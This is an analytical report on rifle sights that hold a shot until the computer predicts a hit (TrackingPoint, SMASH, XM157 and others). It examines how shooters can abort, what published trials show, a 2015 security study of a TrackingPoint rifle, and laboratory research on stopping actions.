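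TrackingPoint also warns that the guided trigger is not a safety. The rifle starts up in Suppressive mode, in which it fires as soon as the shooter pulls the trigger. It will also fire with the power off, so the owner still has a working rifle if the batteries fail. A shooter who is used to the precision modes, where he squeezes the trigger first and then settles his aim, would fire immediately if he did the same in Suppressive mode.

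### SMASH: select, lock and hold

SMASH has separate controls for designating a target and consenting to fire. *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army’s Next-Gen Squad Weapon* (Cox, 2020) describes a demonstration by Devin Schweiss, a company representative, at a trade show in January 2020. The shooter put the crosshairs on a target and held down a button on the front of the rifle while the software searched the image. When the shooter released the button, the sight locked onto the target and showed where to aim. He then held the trigger back and lined up the marks, and the weapon fired when the computer predicted a hit.

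Releasing the button designates a target, while releasing the trigger should withdraw consent to fire. A startled soldier who lets go of both may lock onto something by accident, but he will not fire at it.

Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2026), the brochure for a recent version, gives the sequence as aim, suggest, lock and fire. The "suggest" step was absent from the early TrackingPoint rifle, whose user placed a dot wherever he liked. Wasserbly (2023) reports in the defence publication Janes that SMASH finds an object in the picture and draws a box around it, and the shooter can then select that object. The shooter still designates the target, but he does so by accepting or refusing an object that the software has already singled out. This probably saves time at little risk against a small drone in an empty sky, but in a street, a box around one person could draw the shooter's attention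 away from another.

According to We Are The Mighty's *SMASH2000*, the shooter then waits with the trigger held back while the computer works out the lead. He has to follow the moving aiming point, so with SMASH he can also steer away from the target, at least while he is aiming the barrel by hand.

Smart Shooter's founding patent, *Firearm, aiming system therefor, method of operating the firearm* (Ehrlich, 2018), describes a firing zone that changes size. The zone lies inside the outline of the locked target, and the computer can adjust it for the target's size, range and speed and for the barrel's movement. It can also adjust the zone when it detects enemy fire, a target approaching fast, or nearby movement that suggests "non-targets". The brochure mentions a "dynamically updated firing zone", which suggests that the product uses the basic idea but does not confirm the other details.

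The TrackingPoint shooter sets the width of the zone himself and can see it in the display. If the computer varies the width instead, he cannot easily learn from experience how long he usually has before the rifle fires. If the zone also widens for a target that is approaching quickly, the wait will be shortest when he has had the least time to identify the target.

Ehrlich also describes ways to find a lost target again. Face recognition could recover a person who has left the picture, gone behind cover or crossed paths with someone else. If it worked, this would reduce the risk of the lock jumping to a bystander. But it would also keep the soldier's consent to fire in effect after an interruption. A soldier might be holding the trigger on a man who steps behind a wall and reappears two seconds later with his hands up. The software may be right that this is the same man, but a system that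 dropped the lock would make the soldier look at him again before selecting him again.

Another claim in the patent covers a sight that automatically locks onto the nearest potential target after a shot. A person would designate the first target, and the computer would designate the next. The shooter would still have to pull the trigger, but instead of choosing the second target, he would only decide whether to refuse it.

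### Bypassing the gate

Smart Shooter's brochure advertises an instant switch to a plain aiming dot, and Schweiss told Cox that a shooter could fire without the lock at any time if a close target called for a quicker shot. Ehrlich's application, as reproduced by PatSnap (2014), also mentions that the system will typically include an override. Soldiers have good reason to want one, because a rifle that delays firing until the aim improves is dangerous to a person under attack at ten metres.

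Another patent, *System and method of controlling discharge of a firearm*, builds the bypass into the trigger. After a moderate pull, the gun waits for alignment before firing, while a harder pull fires it at once. The shooter does not have to find a switch, but pull force seems a risky way to record intention. People often grip harder when they are frightened, so some shooters would probably bypass the alignment check without meaning to and lose the delay in which they might have released the trigger.

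### What the documents establish about aborting

The answers below cover only the guided modes. Those for TrackingPoint come mainly from the two manuals, and those for SMASH come from the brochure, Ehrlich's patent documents and the trade press.

| Question | TrackingPoint | SMASH |
|---|---|---|
| Can the operator clear or move the designation? | Yes. On early rifles a second press of the button removed the tag, by Buol's account. On later ones the shooter releases the trigger and squeezes again to place a new tag. | Probably. The patent application mentions a control for unlocking a target. The brochure shows how to lock one but not how to unlock it. |
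| Does releasing the trigger always cancel? | Yes in the precision modes, until the shot itself. In Auto-Acquire, release stops the shot but the rifle keeps the tagged spot for the next pull. | Trade reports indicate that the trigger must be held for a shot to occur. The brochure does not discuss release, or whether the lock survives it. |
| What if the tracker loses the target? | The display shows a message. The M300 manual does not specify the effect on a trigger that the shooter is still holding. | Not in the brochure. The patent describes automatic recovery of the target. |
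| What if it jumps to another object? | The manuals warn that this can happen and leave the shooter to notice and reset the tag. | Not in the brochure. The patent offers face recognition after two people cross. |
| What if someone steps into the line of fire? | No specific function in the M300 manual, only general safety rules. | Not in the brochure. The patent allows the firing zone to change when others are moving nearby. |
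| What does the display tell the operator? | Tag, aiming mark, armed state, wind, kill zone and mode, with an arrow or message when the tag leaves the picture or the tracker loses it. | A box around the target and an aiming point. The brochure mentions no warning of a lost lock. |

Given the gaps in the SMASH column, Smart Shooter's advertising cannot support a strong claim about aborting. The sight may still have these functions, because a brochure is a sales document and armies normally receive manuals and training that the public does not.

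American Security Today, a trade publication, reports that SMASH fires only if the weapon is lined up and the shooter is holding the trigger down. A patent that the database IPqwery lists as Smart Shooter's is consistent with this. According to Gunclaims' *Firearm trigger control device* (2025), the device stops the trigger partway and lets it complete its travel when the computer predicts a hit. If the product follows the patent, a shooter can prevent the shot by letting go before the computer frees the trigger. A shooter whose finger starts to relax as the trigger comes free may be too late.

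### The XM157 and the soldier's own timing

The US Army's newest infantry sight does not hold the shot until the aim is good. When Schweiss gave his demonstration, Smart Shooter and the gunmaker Sig Sauer were competing to supply fire control for the Army's next rifle and automatic rifle. In 2022 the Army chose the XM157 from the American company Vortex Optics. It combines a magnifying sight with a laser rangefinder, atmospheric sensors and a ballistic computer. The soldier measures the range to a target, sees a corrected aiming point in the display and fires with an ordinary trigger.

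The Army's choice of the XM157 does not prove that it had rejected machine timing. Such contests also depend on magnification, weight and price, and the Army has since bought SMASH sights for use against drones. But the two designs give a soldier different opportunities to reconsider. With the XM157, he can look at the corrected aiming point for as long as he likes without having consented to fire, whereas a SMASH user who has pulled the trigger and changes his mind has to act before the rifle fires.

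With the XM157, the rifle fires when the soldier pulls the trigger, even if his aim is off, so an unsteady hand or a late pull makes the shot less accurate. If he switches to a target at a different distance without measuring the range again, the aiming point will also be in the wrong place.

### Remote stations and guns that do the aiming

Smart Shooter has put the same software on weapons that nobody holds. NextGen Defense describes a military trial, Project VANAHEIM, in which the company paired its SMASH Hopper remote weapon station with a reconnaissance vehicle and fitted a SMASH 3000 sight to a heavy machine gun. A network let commanders send targeting data straight to the shooters. The Who Profits research centre reports that the Israeli army uses a remotely controlled version for crowd control in the occupied West Bank. Janes (2022) reports that a flying version, Smash Dragon, sends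 the sight's view back to the drone's operator.

Remote operation affects the operator's chance of aborting a shot, even if the software stays the same. He sees the target only through a camera, and both the picture and his command to stop take time to travel. For the unsteady rifle shooter who needed half a second to let go, the weapon fired first about 14% of the time. If the video and return signal together add 0.3 seconds, that rises to about 22% in the same model. A remote station also usually holds its gun more steadily than a person does, so the weapon fires sooner and leaves less time to abort. An operator behind armour may feel less pressure to shoot, which could help him more than a few extra tenths of a second. The design must also specify what happens if the connection fails while he is holding the trigger, and the safe rule is to treat a lost signal as a release.

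Data from a commander adds another difficulty, because one person may have identified the target while another holds the trigger and sees little more than a mark on a screen. If the shooter notices something odd, he may have about a second to decide whether to trust what he sees over the commander's information.

Some guns go further and correct the aim themselves. The U.S. Army's *Automatic targeting system sets sights on improving hit probability* describes AimLock, in which the weapon moves within a frame the soldier holds. Motors keep the barrel on the target even when the soldier is unsteady or the target moves. A human must still pull the trigger, but the Army says the system "largely takes the Soldier out of the loop".

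That phrase describes the aiming accurately but is misleading about consent. The soldier still chooses whether to pull the trigger. However, the barrel stays on the target when he stops steering, so he can no longer withhold the shot that way. The barrel can also be on target before he touches the trigger, which removes most of the delay between the pull and the shot. Like the tank gunner with a fast gun drive, he has to reconsider before he pulls.

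The Arbel, a rifle system from the Israeli manufacturer IWI, can fire several shots from one trigger pull. According to all4shooters' *IWI Arbel computerised weapon system*, the operator pulls the trigger when he is on target and keeps it pulled, and the weapon fires again each time he comes back on target. IWI's patent, *Firearm with automatic target acquiring and shooting* (Herskowitz, Sobol and Shneorson, 2024), covers a firearm that automatically controls the release of its bullets. A hunter using TrackingPoint's precision modes must squeeze again for a second shot, whereas the Arbel fires again once it is back on target unless the operator releases the trigger. The first bullet may have changed the situation, for instance by making the person fall, and the operator has to notice this while he is still consenting to further shots by holding the trigger.

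Designers can also use a gate to block shots the operator wants to take. A patent of February 2026, summarised in Gunclaims' *Systems and methods for restricting a firearm to less lethal shooting* (2026), describes software that measures a target's height, draws a line across the body and blocks any shot that would land above it or outside permitted areas. This gate uses the target's height as well as the aim, but it may still permit a shot at the legs of the wrong person. The line may also fall in the wrong place if the target is crouching or standing behind a low wall, unless the software allows for the change in visible height.

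### Who decides, according to the makers

Makers usually insist that the operator decides when the weapon fires. *Compliance by Design V*, an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, reports that Israeli firms present their systems with autonomous functions as letting the operator decide whether to engage and abort if necessary. The passage is headed "Industry Rhetoric vs Design Reality". Scott Thompson, Smart Shooter's American manager, gave a version of this account in May 2026, saying that the user identifies the target and locks onto it, after which SMASH follows it and "synchronizes the shot" (Schogol 2026, *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones*). The company had used almost the same sentence about its armed drone in January 2022.

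Smart Shooter uses the word "synchronizes" for choosing the moment a bullet leaves, but its text for special forces calls this choice a decision by the computer. The text considers a gunman hiding behind a hostage. If the shooter "commits and pulls the trigger", the company says, the rifle will fire only when the computer makes the "split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire" (Smart Shooter, 2025).

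Both descriptions can be true of the same shot because they concern different decisions. The shooter decides whether the weapon may fire at the target, and the computer determines when it fires while he holds the trigger. TrackingPoint's own material, as presented in the American Shooting Journal's *Smart Gun*, describes holding the trigger as a signal of the shooter's intent to fire. Modern Firearms' *Tracking Point*, an independent reference page, calls this "a general permission", which seems more accurate because the shooter intends to fire at a target but not at a particular instant.

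A reader of Weiss's review objected that there was nothing new in this, because the computer merely waits for a good sight picture as every rifleman does. That is a fair account of the aiming. But a rifleman also watches the target while he waits, and anything he sees can stop him from pulling the trigger. The computer checks only alignment. The shooter can still watch for everything else, but to act on a doubt he must now move his finger before the marks meet.

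In the hostage case, suppose the shooter locks onto the gunman and holds the trigger. A second and a half later, the gunman drops his weapon. The shooter needs half a second to see this and let go, but the marks meet after 0.4 seconds, and the rifle fires and hits a man who has just surrendered. The shooter and the computer both did what the company describes. The shooter decided to shoot an armed man, and the computer timed the shot to hit the man he had chosen.

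## Firing trials and security tests

Soldiers in several countries have fired SMASH at drones and ground targets since 2020. Most reports of these firings call them successful without giving a hit rate, and the two that give one rely on Smart Shooter's own announcements. The US Army should have better data from a comparison that used thousands of rounds, but its announcement of that test included no results.

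### What the trials counted

The brochure for the SMASH 3000 compares the sight with a red-dot sight, which shows only an aiming dot. Shooters stood without support and fired at moving targets 100 m away. Smart Shooter reports that both trainees and experienced shooters hit with 80% of their first rounds using SMASH and no more than 20% using the red dot. The company calls these "sample test results" and does not give the number of shooters or rounds.

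Without those numbers, a reader cannot tell how reliable the 80% figure is. Four hits in five shots make 80%, and so do 40 in 50, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 28% to 99% for five shots and from 66% to 90% for fifty. It is plausible that trainees did as well as experienced shooters, because a firing gate makes an unsteady shooter wait longer instead of missing. The chart does not show how long either group waited.

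The same brochure claims that SMASH "ensures a first-round hit", although the company's chart shows that one first round in five missed. Task & Purpose used a similar phrase in its headline, *The Army is officially adopting a ‘guaranteed hit’ smart scope*.

The other hit figures come from a two-day Dutch Army trial in the Austrian mountains. According to sUAS News' *Dutch Army Tests Smart Shooter’s SMASH solution in the Austrian high mountains* (2021), soldiers hit all 67 hovering and moving drones at up to 200 m in fog and blowing snow. Mönch's *High-Altitude Trials Score 100% Success* attributes the announcement to Smart Shooter, although the Dutch armed forces also described the trial on Facebook.

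The soldiers fired up to three shots at each drone, so a perfect score does not mean that every shot hit. If each shot had an independent 78% chance of hitting, close to the 80% in the brochure, the soldiers would hit all 67 drones about half the time. The brochure also gives the current sight's daytime range against small drones as 100 m, half the longest firing distance in Austria, so shots at 200 m may have been unusual.

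In an earlier Dutch trial at 't Harde, most of the shooters saw the sight for the first time that morning and then used it to shoot down drones at up to 150 m, according to Shephard Media's *Dutch Army tests SMASH counter-UAS solution*. This suggests that soldiers can learn the controls quickly, but the company called the trial a success in its statement without giving the number of hits.

The US Army's test at Aberdeen Proving Ground had the best design. *Fire Control-Enabled Rifle Sight Tested by US Army* (Ball, 2020) reports that testers compared SMASH with the Army's standard sights and recorded the data. A project officer said his office still had to collect the data and decide what to do next.

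| Trial | Shooters | Targets | Rounds | Hits with the computer | Hits without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Feather, US Army laboratory, 1995 | Engineer with the computer, sniper without | One target at 800 m | 10 each | 9 within the target's width | 1 |
| Aberdeen, US Army, 2020 | Not given | Fixed, pop-up and moving, 25–400 m | Thousands | Not given | Not given |
| 't Harde, Dutch forces | Mostly first-time users | Drones at up to 150 m | Not given | Not given | No comparison given |
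| Austria, Dutch Army, 2021 | Dutch soldiers | 67 drones at up to 200 m | Up to 3 per drone | All 67 drones | No comparison given |
| Smart Shooter's chart | Trainees and experienced shooters | Moving targets at 100 m | Not given | 80% of first rounds | At most 20% of first rounds |

Later reports describe more firings but give few measurements. *Smart Shooter awarded contract for new SMASH 2000L rifle-mounted fire control* (Wasserbly, 2022) cites the company's account that the US Marine Corps fired weapons with the sight in August 2022. Fox News' *U.S. Army deploys cutting edge 13M smart rifle scopes* describes a US cavalry soldier aiming it at drones during an exercise in Germany in June 2025. British and American soldiers also used SMASH in the VANAHEIM trials that year. Calibre Defence's *SMASH 3000 for heavy machine guns unveiled* (2025) concludes from those trials that no single device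 can deal with drones.

The target can also make a hit easier to score than it would be in combat. A photograph in the U.S. Army's *Drone busting* shows a soldier practising with SMASH on a balloon attached to a drone at a US counter-drone course in August 2025. Using a balloon keeps the drone intact for the next student, but a balloon bursts when a bullet touches it, while a real drone may keep flying with a hole in it.

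Two of the five trials in the table gave figures for shooting without the computer, and in White Feather's comparison only one shooter had live wind data. In 2026, US Army soldiers tested shotguns to create a control group for counter-drone technology, according to *The Army turns to an old standby to take down drones* (Terrill, 2026). A shotgun needs no computer and spreads many pellets, so it is a stricter standard of comparison than a rifle with a red dot sight.

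The Army did not publish hit rates from the shotgun tests, as Gândul's *Armata SUA testează o armă clasică împotriva celei mai moderne amenințări* notes. The main shooters were marksmanship instructors, so even good results might not apply to ordinary soldiers. The unit that ran the tests planned to report its conclusions to Army officials by the end of 2026.

### What a hit rate leaves out

A firing gate can raise the hit rate by refusing difficult shots. Take the unsteady shooter from the rifle model, whose aim scatters by 2 mrad per axis, and give him a drone 30 cm across that stays in view for two seconds at 100 m. With a gate, he fires at most once at each drone. Without one, he fires every half second until he hits, up to four times. If the ammunition scatters by 0.3 mrad per axis, the model gives roughly these results:

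| Arrangement | Shots that hit | Drones hit | Misses per 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gate (0.5 mrad) | over 99% | 46% | under 1 |
| Gate as wide as the drone (1.5 mrad) | 85% | 85% | 15 |
| No gate, up to four shots | 24% | 67% | about 210 |

The narrow gate would rank first in a trial that counted only shots but last in one that counted drones, because more than half of the drones escape without the rifle ever firing at them. The exact figures depend on the model's assumption that each check of the aim is independent, but with any gate narrow enough to block most shots, some targets will escape before the rifle fires.

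The Dutch result partly avoids this problem because it counts drones. A drone that escaped before the rifle fired should have prevented a perfect score. But a soldier can take as long as he needs to fire at a hovering target, and the announcement did not include waiting times.

Operators also refuse shots. For example, a soldier holding the trigger on a drone might recognise it as one of his own side's and let go. His decision would not appear in a count of shots, and it would count as a failure in a score based on drones hit. All 67 drones in the Austrian trial were meant to be shot at, so the trial could not test whether a soldier would change his mind in time. Such a test needs targets that he should spare, including some that he can identify only after he has pulled the trigger.

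White Feather's engineers measured one part of designation, how accurately an engineer could mark a single target. They recorded the picture from the sight during the 1995 comparison, so Von Wahlde could measure the engineer's marks separately from the bullets' impacts. At 800 m, all the marks lay within a circle about 33 cm across, centred on the target, while the bullets spread over about 92 cm.

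Ordinary marksmanship scores have similar gaps. Marine Corps Times' *How an unprecedented shooting study may shake up Marine marksmanship* (2023) describes researchers who want to know more than whether a bullet hit the torso and have built a tool that can show the time between shots. For defence against drones, an analysis that Gândul summarises proposes counting how often the weapon prevents an injury in repeated tests that include surprise. A soldier may hit a drone and still be injured when it explodes two metres away.

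### The Pentagon's findings on the XM157

The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has published independent findings on the XM157, the sight that shows a corrected aiming point and lets the soldier decide when to fire. Soldiers who tried it in an October 2023 demonstration rated its usability "below average/failing", according to *Next Generation Squad Weapons (NGSW) Weapons and Ammunition (W&A)*, part of DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2024. The new XM7 rifle fitted with the sight also had a low probability of completing a 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure.

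That second finding covers the rifle and sight together, so it does not show how often the sight alone failed. The office asked the Army to improve the reliability of the sight and both new weapons. The usability finding is more clearly about the sight, although *Soldiers Give the Army's New Rifle Optic Low Ratings* (2025) notes that the public document contained no specific feedback on the rifles for comparison.

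The Army made technical changes and tested the weapons again at Fort Campbell in October 2024. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) updated the results in March 2026, by which time the Army had dropped the X from the sight's name. Soldiers consistently passed their shooting qualification and showed they could engage targets at extended distances. But complaints about the sight's ergonomics persisted, and the system's reliability still needed improvement. DOT&E also found that most of the M250 automatic rifles fitted with the sight did not "retain zero", meaning the sight and barrel did not stay aligned.

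The public summary does not give the size of the shift or its cause, which could be the sight, its mount or the gun. Even a shift of 1 mrad would move the point of impact 60 cm at 600 m, and neither the display nor a firing gate would reveal it.

The guns lost their zero both in the airborne test and at Fort Campbell. A soldier could find the shift with a test shot, but he is unlikely to fire one between an airborne landing and the first engagement.

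DOT&E stopped overseeing operational tests of the sight in July 2025 because the planned tests were complete. Its summary contains no hit rates. *What's the firepower like for the Army's new rifle?* (South, 2023) reports that the Army's side-by-side trials with the older weapons mainly examined how soldiers used and carried the guns. There is therefore no public measurement of how many more targets a soldier hits with the computer than without it.

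### The TrackingPoint security study

In 2015, security researchers Runa Sandvik and Michael Auger showed that someone other than the shooter could falsify a rifle's ballistic data. They spent a year studying a $13,000 TrackingPoint rifle and presented the work that August at the Black Hat security conference as *When IoT Attacks* (Auger and Sandvik, 2015).

The researchers changed the data behind the rifle's ballistic solution so that the bullet hit a different target from the one the shooter had chosen. *Hackers can change this sniper rifle's target* (Lorenzetti, 2015) describes a demonstration for Wired in which the bullet hit the bullseye the researchers had picked. They could also stop the rifle from firing. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Hackers Have Figured Out How to Control Smart Rifles*, they could make their changes without the user's knowledge.

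Neither account reports that the researchers made the rifle fire without someone pulling the trigger. It would be surprising if both had left out such an alarming result, and it would not fit TrackingPoint's description of a trigger that only the shooter's finger can release. The study therefore does not refute the makers' claim that a person must consent to every shot.

It further weakens the idea that the person knows what he is consenting to. Suppose a hunter tags a deer, sees nothing wrong and holds the trigger, and altered data then sends the bullet a metre to the left. He could have let go at any time before the shot, but nothing in the display gave him a reason to. Since the aiming mark also moves away from the tag in normal use, a false correction can look much like a true one.

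TrackingPoint's founder, John McHale, thanked the researchers and promised a software update. He also said that responsibility for a gun's safety ultimately lies with the shooter. That is a fair rule for choosing a target and checking what stands behind it, but not if the ballistic data is false, because even a careful hunter will check the ground behind the deer and the bullet will go somewhere else.

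The study covered only one company's rifle in 2015, before the promised update, so it does not show that SMASH or the M157 has the same weakness. But operators depend on data they cannot see even when nobody has tampered with it. In the White Feather trial, the engineer's lowest shot landed well away from the rest, and Von Wahlde suspected that the motion sensors had drifted. If he was right, the computer released that shot because its faulty measurements indicated that the aim was good.

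A test shot would reveal tampering that had already happened, but not an error that arose afterwards. Displaying the range, wind and ammunition type behind each firing solution could help a shooter notice an absurd value, but he would still have to trust that the computer was using the values shown.

### Stray rounds

A rifle bullet that misses a drone may land kilometres away, near people the shooter never saw. A gate should reduce these misses by holding back shots that are likely to miss. BGR's *US Marines Are Using This New Anti-Drone Smart Scope* describes SMASH as working this way. In the model above, a gate as wide as the drone cuts misses from about 210 per hundred drones to 15 and increases the number of drones hit. If real soldiers got even part of that improvement, an army shooting at drones over a town would have a strong reason to prefer the gate.

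Supporters can also point to how much ammunition soldiers fire for each hit. DVIDS's *Enhancing Soldier Proficiency* repeats an estimate that the US military fired about 250,000 rounds for every insurgent killed in the global war on terrorism, but acknowledges that the figure does not account for the type of weapon or how soldiers used it. Soldiers fire many rounds to keep an enemy under cover, without aiming at a particular person, and a gate that delays the shot until the weapon is well aimed at one designated target is of little use for that.

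None of the trials with published results tracked where stray rounds landed. White Feather came closest, because its engineers plotted where both men's bullets struck at the target, but one uneven contest between two shooters is not enough to establish how often machine-timed shots generally go astray.

Smart Shooter's chart implies 20 misses per hundred first rounds with SMASH and at least 80 without it. Those are the most favourable figures for the claim, but they come from the seller and exclude later shots at the same target. The Austrian trial gives only limits on the number of misses. Soldiers fired at most 201 rounds at the 67 drones, so up to 134 could have missed. At a hit rate of 78% per shot, about 17 would have missed. No group used ordinary sights, so even an exact count would not show how many stray rounds the computer prevented.

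The Aberdeen comparison could probably show how many rounds miss with each sight, since the testers recorded hits for both. Counting rounds takes little equipment. The Company Leader's *Rate of Fire Against Men* (2024) describes how a range officer calculated the total fired by subtracting the rounds a team returned from the rounds it received, then compared that total with the hits. In the article's made-up example, a team with ordinary rifles fires 148 rounds and puts 16 into the plate that marks a lethal hit. An army that wanted to know about bystanders would also have to record where the other 132 rounds went.

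A low miss rate does not make a shot safe for people beyond the target, because a small drone may not stop a rifle bullet that hits it. The shooter also bypasses the gate when firing with the plain aiming dot. If the shooter designates a bystander by mistake, a higher hit rate makes that person more likely to be shot.

The sight may also change which shots soldiers are willing to take. A soldier with an ordinary rifle might not fire at a drone above a crowded street because most of his bullets would miss. With the wide gate in the model, he would have an 85% chance of a hit and might reasonably shoot. Each bullet would be much safer than one from the ordinary rifle, but the people in the street would face a risk they wouldn't face if he held his fire. To measure that effect, a trial would have to count the shots soldiers decline as well as the ones they take.

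## Laboratory experiments on stopping a shot and relying on a machine's advice

None of the firing trials measured how quickly a soldier can cancel a shot. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem for decades by asking volunteers to press keys and occasionally signalling them to stop. Other experiments examine the decision to shoot, including how often people fire at someone they should spare and how readily they change their minds when a machine disagrees.

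### The race between going and stopping

In the stop-signal task, the standard laboratory test of stopping, a volunteer presses a left or right key as soon as an arrow appears on a screen. On about a quarter of the trials, a cross replaces the arrow a moment later, and the volunteer must try not to press. In 1984 Gordon Logan and William Cowan explained the results as a race between a "go" process, which the arrow starts, and a "stop" process, which the cross starts. The volunteer presses the key unless the stop process finishes first. *Stopping eyes and hands* explains that a later cross gives the go process a longer head start, so the volunteer is more likely to press the key anyway.

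A successful stop leaves no key press to time, so researchers have to infer how long stopping takes. Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, recommend adjusting the delay between the arrow and the cross. The computer lengthens it after each success and shortens it after each failure, often by 0.05 s, until the volunteer fails about half the time. Suppose the delay then averages 0.25 s, and half of the volunteer's ordinary key presses come within 0.48 s of the arrow. Stopping takes about 0.48 − 0.25 = 0.23 s, just fast enough to prevent the slower half of the presses.

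Healthy young adults typically need 0.2 to 0.25 s to stop in such tasks. That time includes noticing the stop signal, and Verbruggen and colleagues advise experimenters to choose one that is easy to detect. A shooter will probably need longer, because a man lowering a gun is harder to notice than a cross on a screen, and the shooter must also work out what the movement means. Even in the laboratory, people sometimes fail to begin stopping at all, and some press the key when the arrow and the cross appear together.

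Volunteers who expect a stop signal tend to wait for it, so experimenters tell them not to wait. A rifleman with an ordinary trigger can similarly delay his shot by pulling more slowly when he is suspicious. When a computer times the shot, a shooter who is already holding the trigger cannot slow it down, although he can steer a hand-aimed rifle away from the target.

The movements also differ. The volunteer stops by not completing a press, but the shooter has already pressed the trigger and must make a new movement to release it. The time people take to start an action may therefore be a better guide to how quickly a shooter can release the trigger than the time they take to cancel one.

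### How quickly police officers start and stop

The Force Science Institute, an American organisation that trains police and investigators in human performance, measured how quickly 102 experienced officers in Arizona could start and stop pulling a trigger. Police1's *Can cops really avoid 'extra' shots?* contains the institute's own account of the study, by Bill Lewinski, William Hudson and Jennifer Dysterheft. Each officer faced a board of coloured lights and held a non-firing pistol that recorded the timing of trigger pulls.

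In one test, officers already had the gun aimed and a finger on the trigger, and had only to pull it once when a green light came on. They began to move the trigger after 0.25 s on average, with a range of 0.17 to 0.5 s. In a harder test, they had to fire if all three lights in a cluster came on and hold fire if only one or two did. This small decision raised the average to 0.56 s, and 3% of the shots were mistakes. When officers had to watch whole rows of lights, with other colours as distractions, the average fell to 0.46 s because they learned to anticipate the pattern, but the share of mistaken shots rose to 8%.

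The researchers told officers to keep pulling the trigger while a light was on and to stop the instant it went off. On average, officers completed one more pull and began another, while the slowest completed six more. Active Response Training, a firearms instructor's website, gives an average of 0.35 s as the time needed to register that a threat has ended and stop shooting. That is roughly consistent with one or two extra pulls if officers fire about every quarter of a second, as the site also reports.

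Lewinski and his colleagues write that an officer who took 0.56 s to react to a stop signal could fire three or four extra rounds. But the 0.56 s comes from the test of starting, not of stopping. The number of rounds also looks high, because Lewinski told Police Magazine that an officer can fire a semi-automatic pistol four times in one second, which allows about two rounds in 0.56 s.

Police1 does not identify who paid for the tests, but the institute has an interest in the findings because it teaches them in a five-day certification course. Lewinski also explains his research to courts and investigators on behalf of officers who have shot people, and according to Police Magazine, his work has kept a number of them out of prison. The reaction times are plausible, since a quarter of a second is an ordinary result for a simple light, but the institute's interest is a reason for more caution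 about applying them to gunfights. An officer in a real encounter might react more slowly because the scene is confusing, as the institute argues, but he might also see the danger ending before it has fully ended.

### The race when a computer times the shot

With a held trigger, the "go" process takes place in the weapon, and the shooter can stop the shot by releasing the trigger before the weapon fires. Logan and Cowan's model assumes that going and stopping do not affect each other, but *Stopping eyes and hands* presents evidence that they do in people. The assumption may suit a rifle better, because the shooter's doubt does not affect the computer unless it changes how he holds the weapon.

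In the earlier model of an unsteady shooter, the computer checks the aim every 0.1 s. At each check the gate stays closed with probability exp(−*r*²/2*σ*²), where *r* is the radius of the gate and *σ* the scatter of the aim. If the shooter needs *n* checks' worth of time to notice a change and let go, the chance that the weapon fires first is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*n* *r*² / 2*σ*²)

For a gate of 0.5 mrad, a scatter of 2 mrad and a stopping time of 0.4 s (*n* = 4), this gives a chance of about 12% that the shot comes first. If training or a better mount halves the scatter to 1 mrad, the mean wait falls from 3.3 s to about 0.85 s, and the chance rises to about 39%. The increase is steep because the formula squares the scatter, so halving it quadruples the exponent.

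The stopping time also matters. The table uses 0.2 s for a fast laboratory result, 0.4 s for the case above, 0.6 s to approximate the officers' time for a simple decision, and 1 s for a confusing scene.

| Time to notice and let go | Scatter 2 mrad | Scatter 1 mrad | Scatter 0.4 mrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 6% | 22% | 79% |
| 0.4 s | 12% | 39% | 96% |
| 0.6 s | 17% | 53% | 99% |
| 1.0 s | 27% | 71% | over 99% |

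An ordinary trigger pull is also hard to stop once it has begun, so these figures don't count against the held trigger alone. Jason (2010), in *Shooting Dynamics*, compares the problem to clicking a computer mouse just after noticing that the window has closed. If a shooter needs 0.4 s to notice a change and stop, any change in the last 0.4 s before a shot comes too late with either trigger.

For a rough but fairer comparison, suppose that something that ought to prevent the shot, such as a child stepping out or an enemy surrendering, happens once every 100 seconds on average. With an ordinary trigger, it will happen in the last 0.4 s before about 0.4% of shots. With a held trigger and a mean wait of 3.3 s, the chance that it happens during the wait is about 3%. The weapon fires before the shooter can stop it in 12% of those cases, or again about 0.4% overall. If the scatter is halved, the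 chance of such an event during the wait falls below 1%, but the weapon fires first in 39% of those cases, for a total of about 0.3%.

Better aim therefore makes it harder to act on a doubt, but it also leaves less time for a reason to doubt to arise. In this model, the gate does not make a late change more dangerous overall, as long as the shooter keeps watching the target and can let go of the trigger as quickly as he could have stopped pulling it.

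Both conditions are questionable. A shooter concentrating on bringing two marks together may miss the change. If so, the weapon fires every time, and the share of shots that should not have happened rises from 0.4% to about 3%. A rifleman with an ordinary trigger can be just as inattentive while steadying his aim, but he still has to pull the trigger at the end.

### Firing at someone who should be spared

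People can shoot the wrong person because something changes during the wait, but they also fire at targets they should have spared from the start. Psychologists study this second kind of error with tasks in which one response becomes a habit. In the Sustained Attention to Response Task, people respond to frequent signals and hold back when a rare one appears. Wilson, Helton and colleagues used the same structure to study friendly fire, with many simulated enemies and few friends. In 2025, *Examining cognition in action* reported that soldiers' results on such laboratory tasks predicted how well they did in simulated combat drills, including one in which they had to decide whether to shoot.

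Adam Biggs, Matthew Cain and Stephen Mitroff tested whether people can learn to stop themselves from shooting. According to Labroots (2015), 88 young adults played a shooting game on a Nintendo Wii. The researchers compared the number of civilians each player shot with scores on a test of stopping and with questionnaires about impulsiveness and attention. In *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, they report that a weak ability to stop a response that had already started predicted civilian casualties, while a general tendency to act too quickly did not.

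Some of the players then trained on two stopping tasks in three one-hour sessions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Itchy Trigger Finger?* Others practised searching for objects in pictures. The players who had practised stopping tended to shoot fewer civilians afterwards, while those who had practised searching showed no change, according to the Association's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*. This makes it less likely that the improvement came merely from doing any kind of training.

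According to Duke Today (2015), the US Army Research Office paid for the study, and the researchers did not yet know how long the benefit would last or which part of the training produced it. The study also used a game controller, which is a poor substitute for a rifle. Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues note in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?* that earlier experiments of this kind had used untrained people, simulated weapons or both. Their own study used live-fire exercises.

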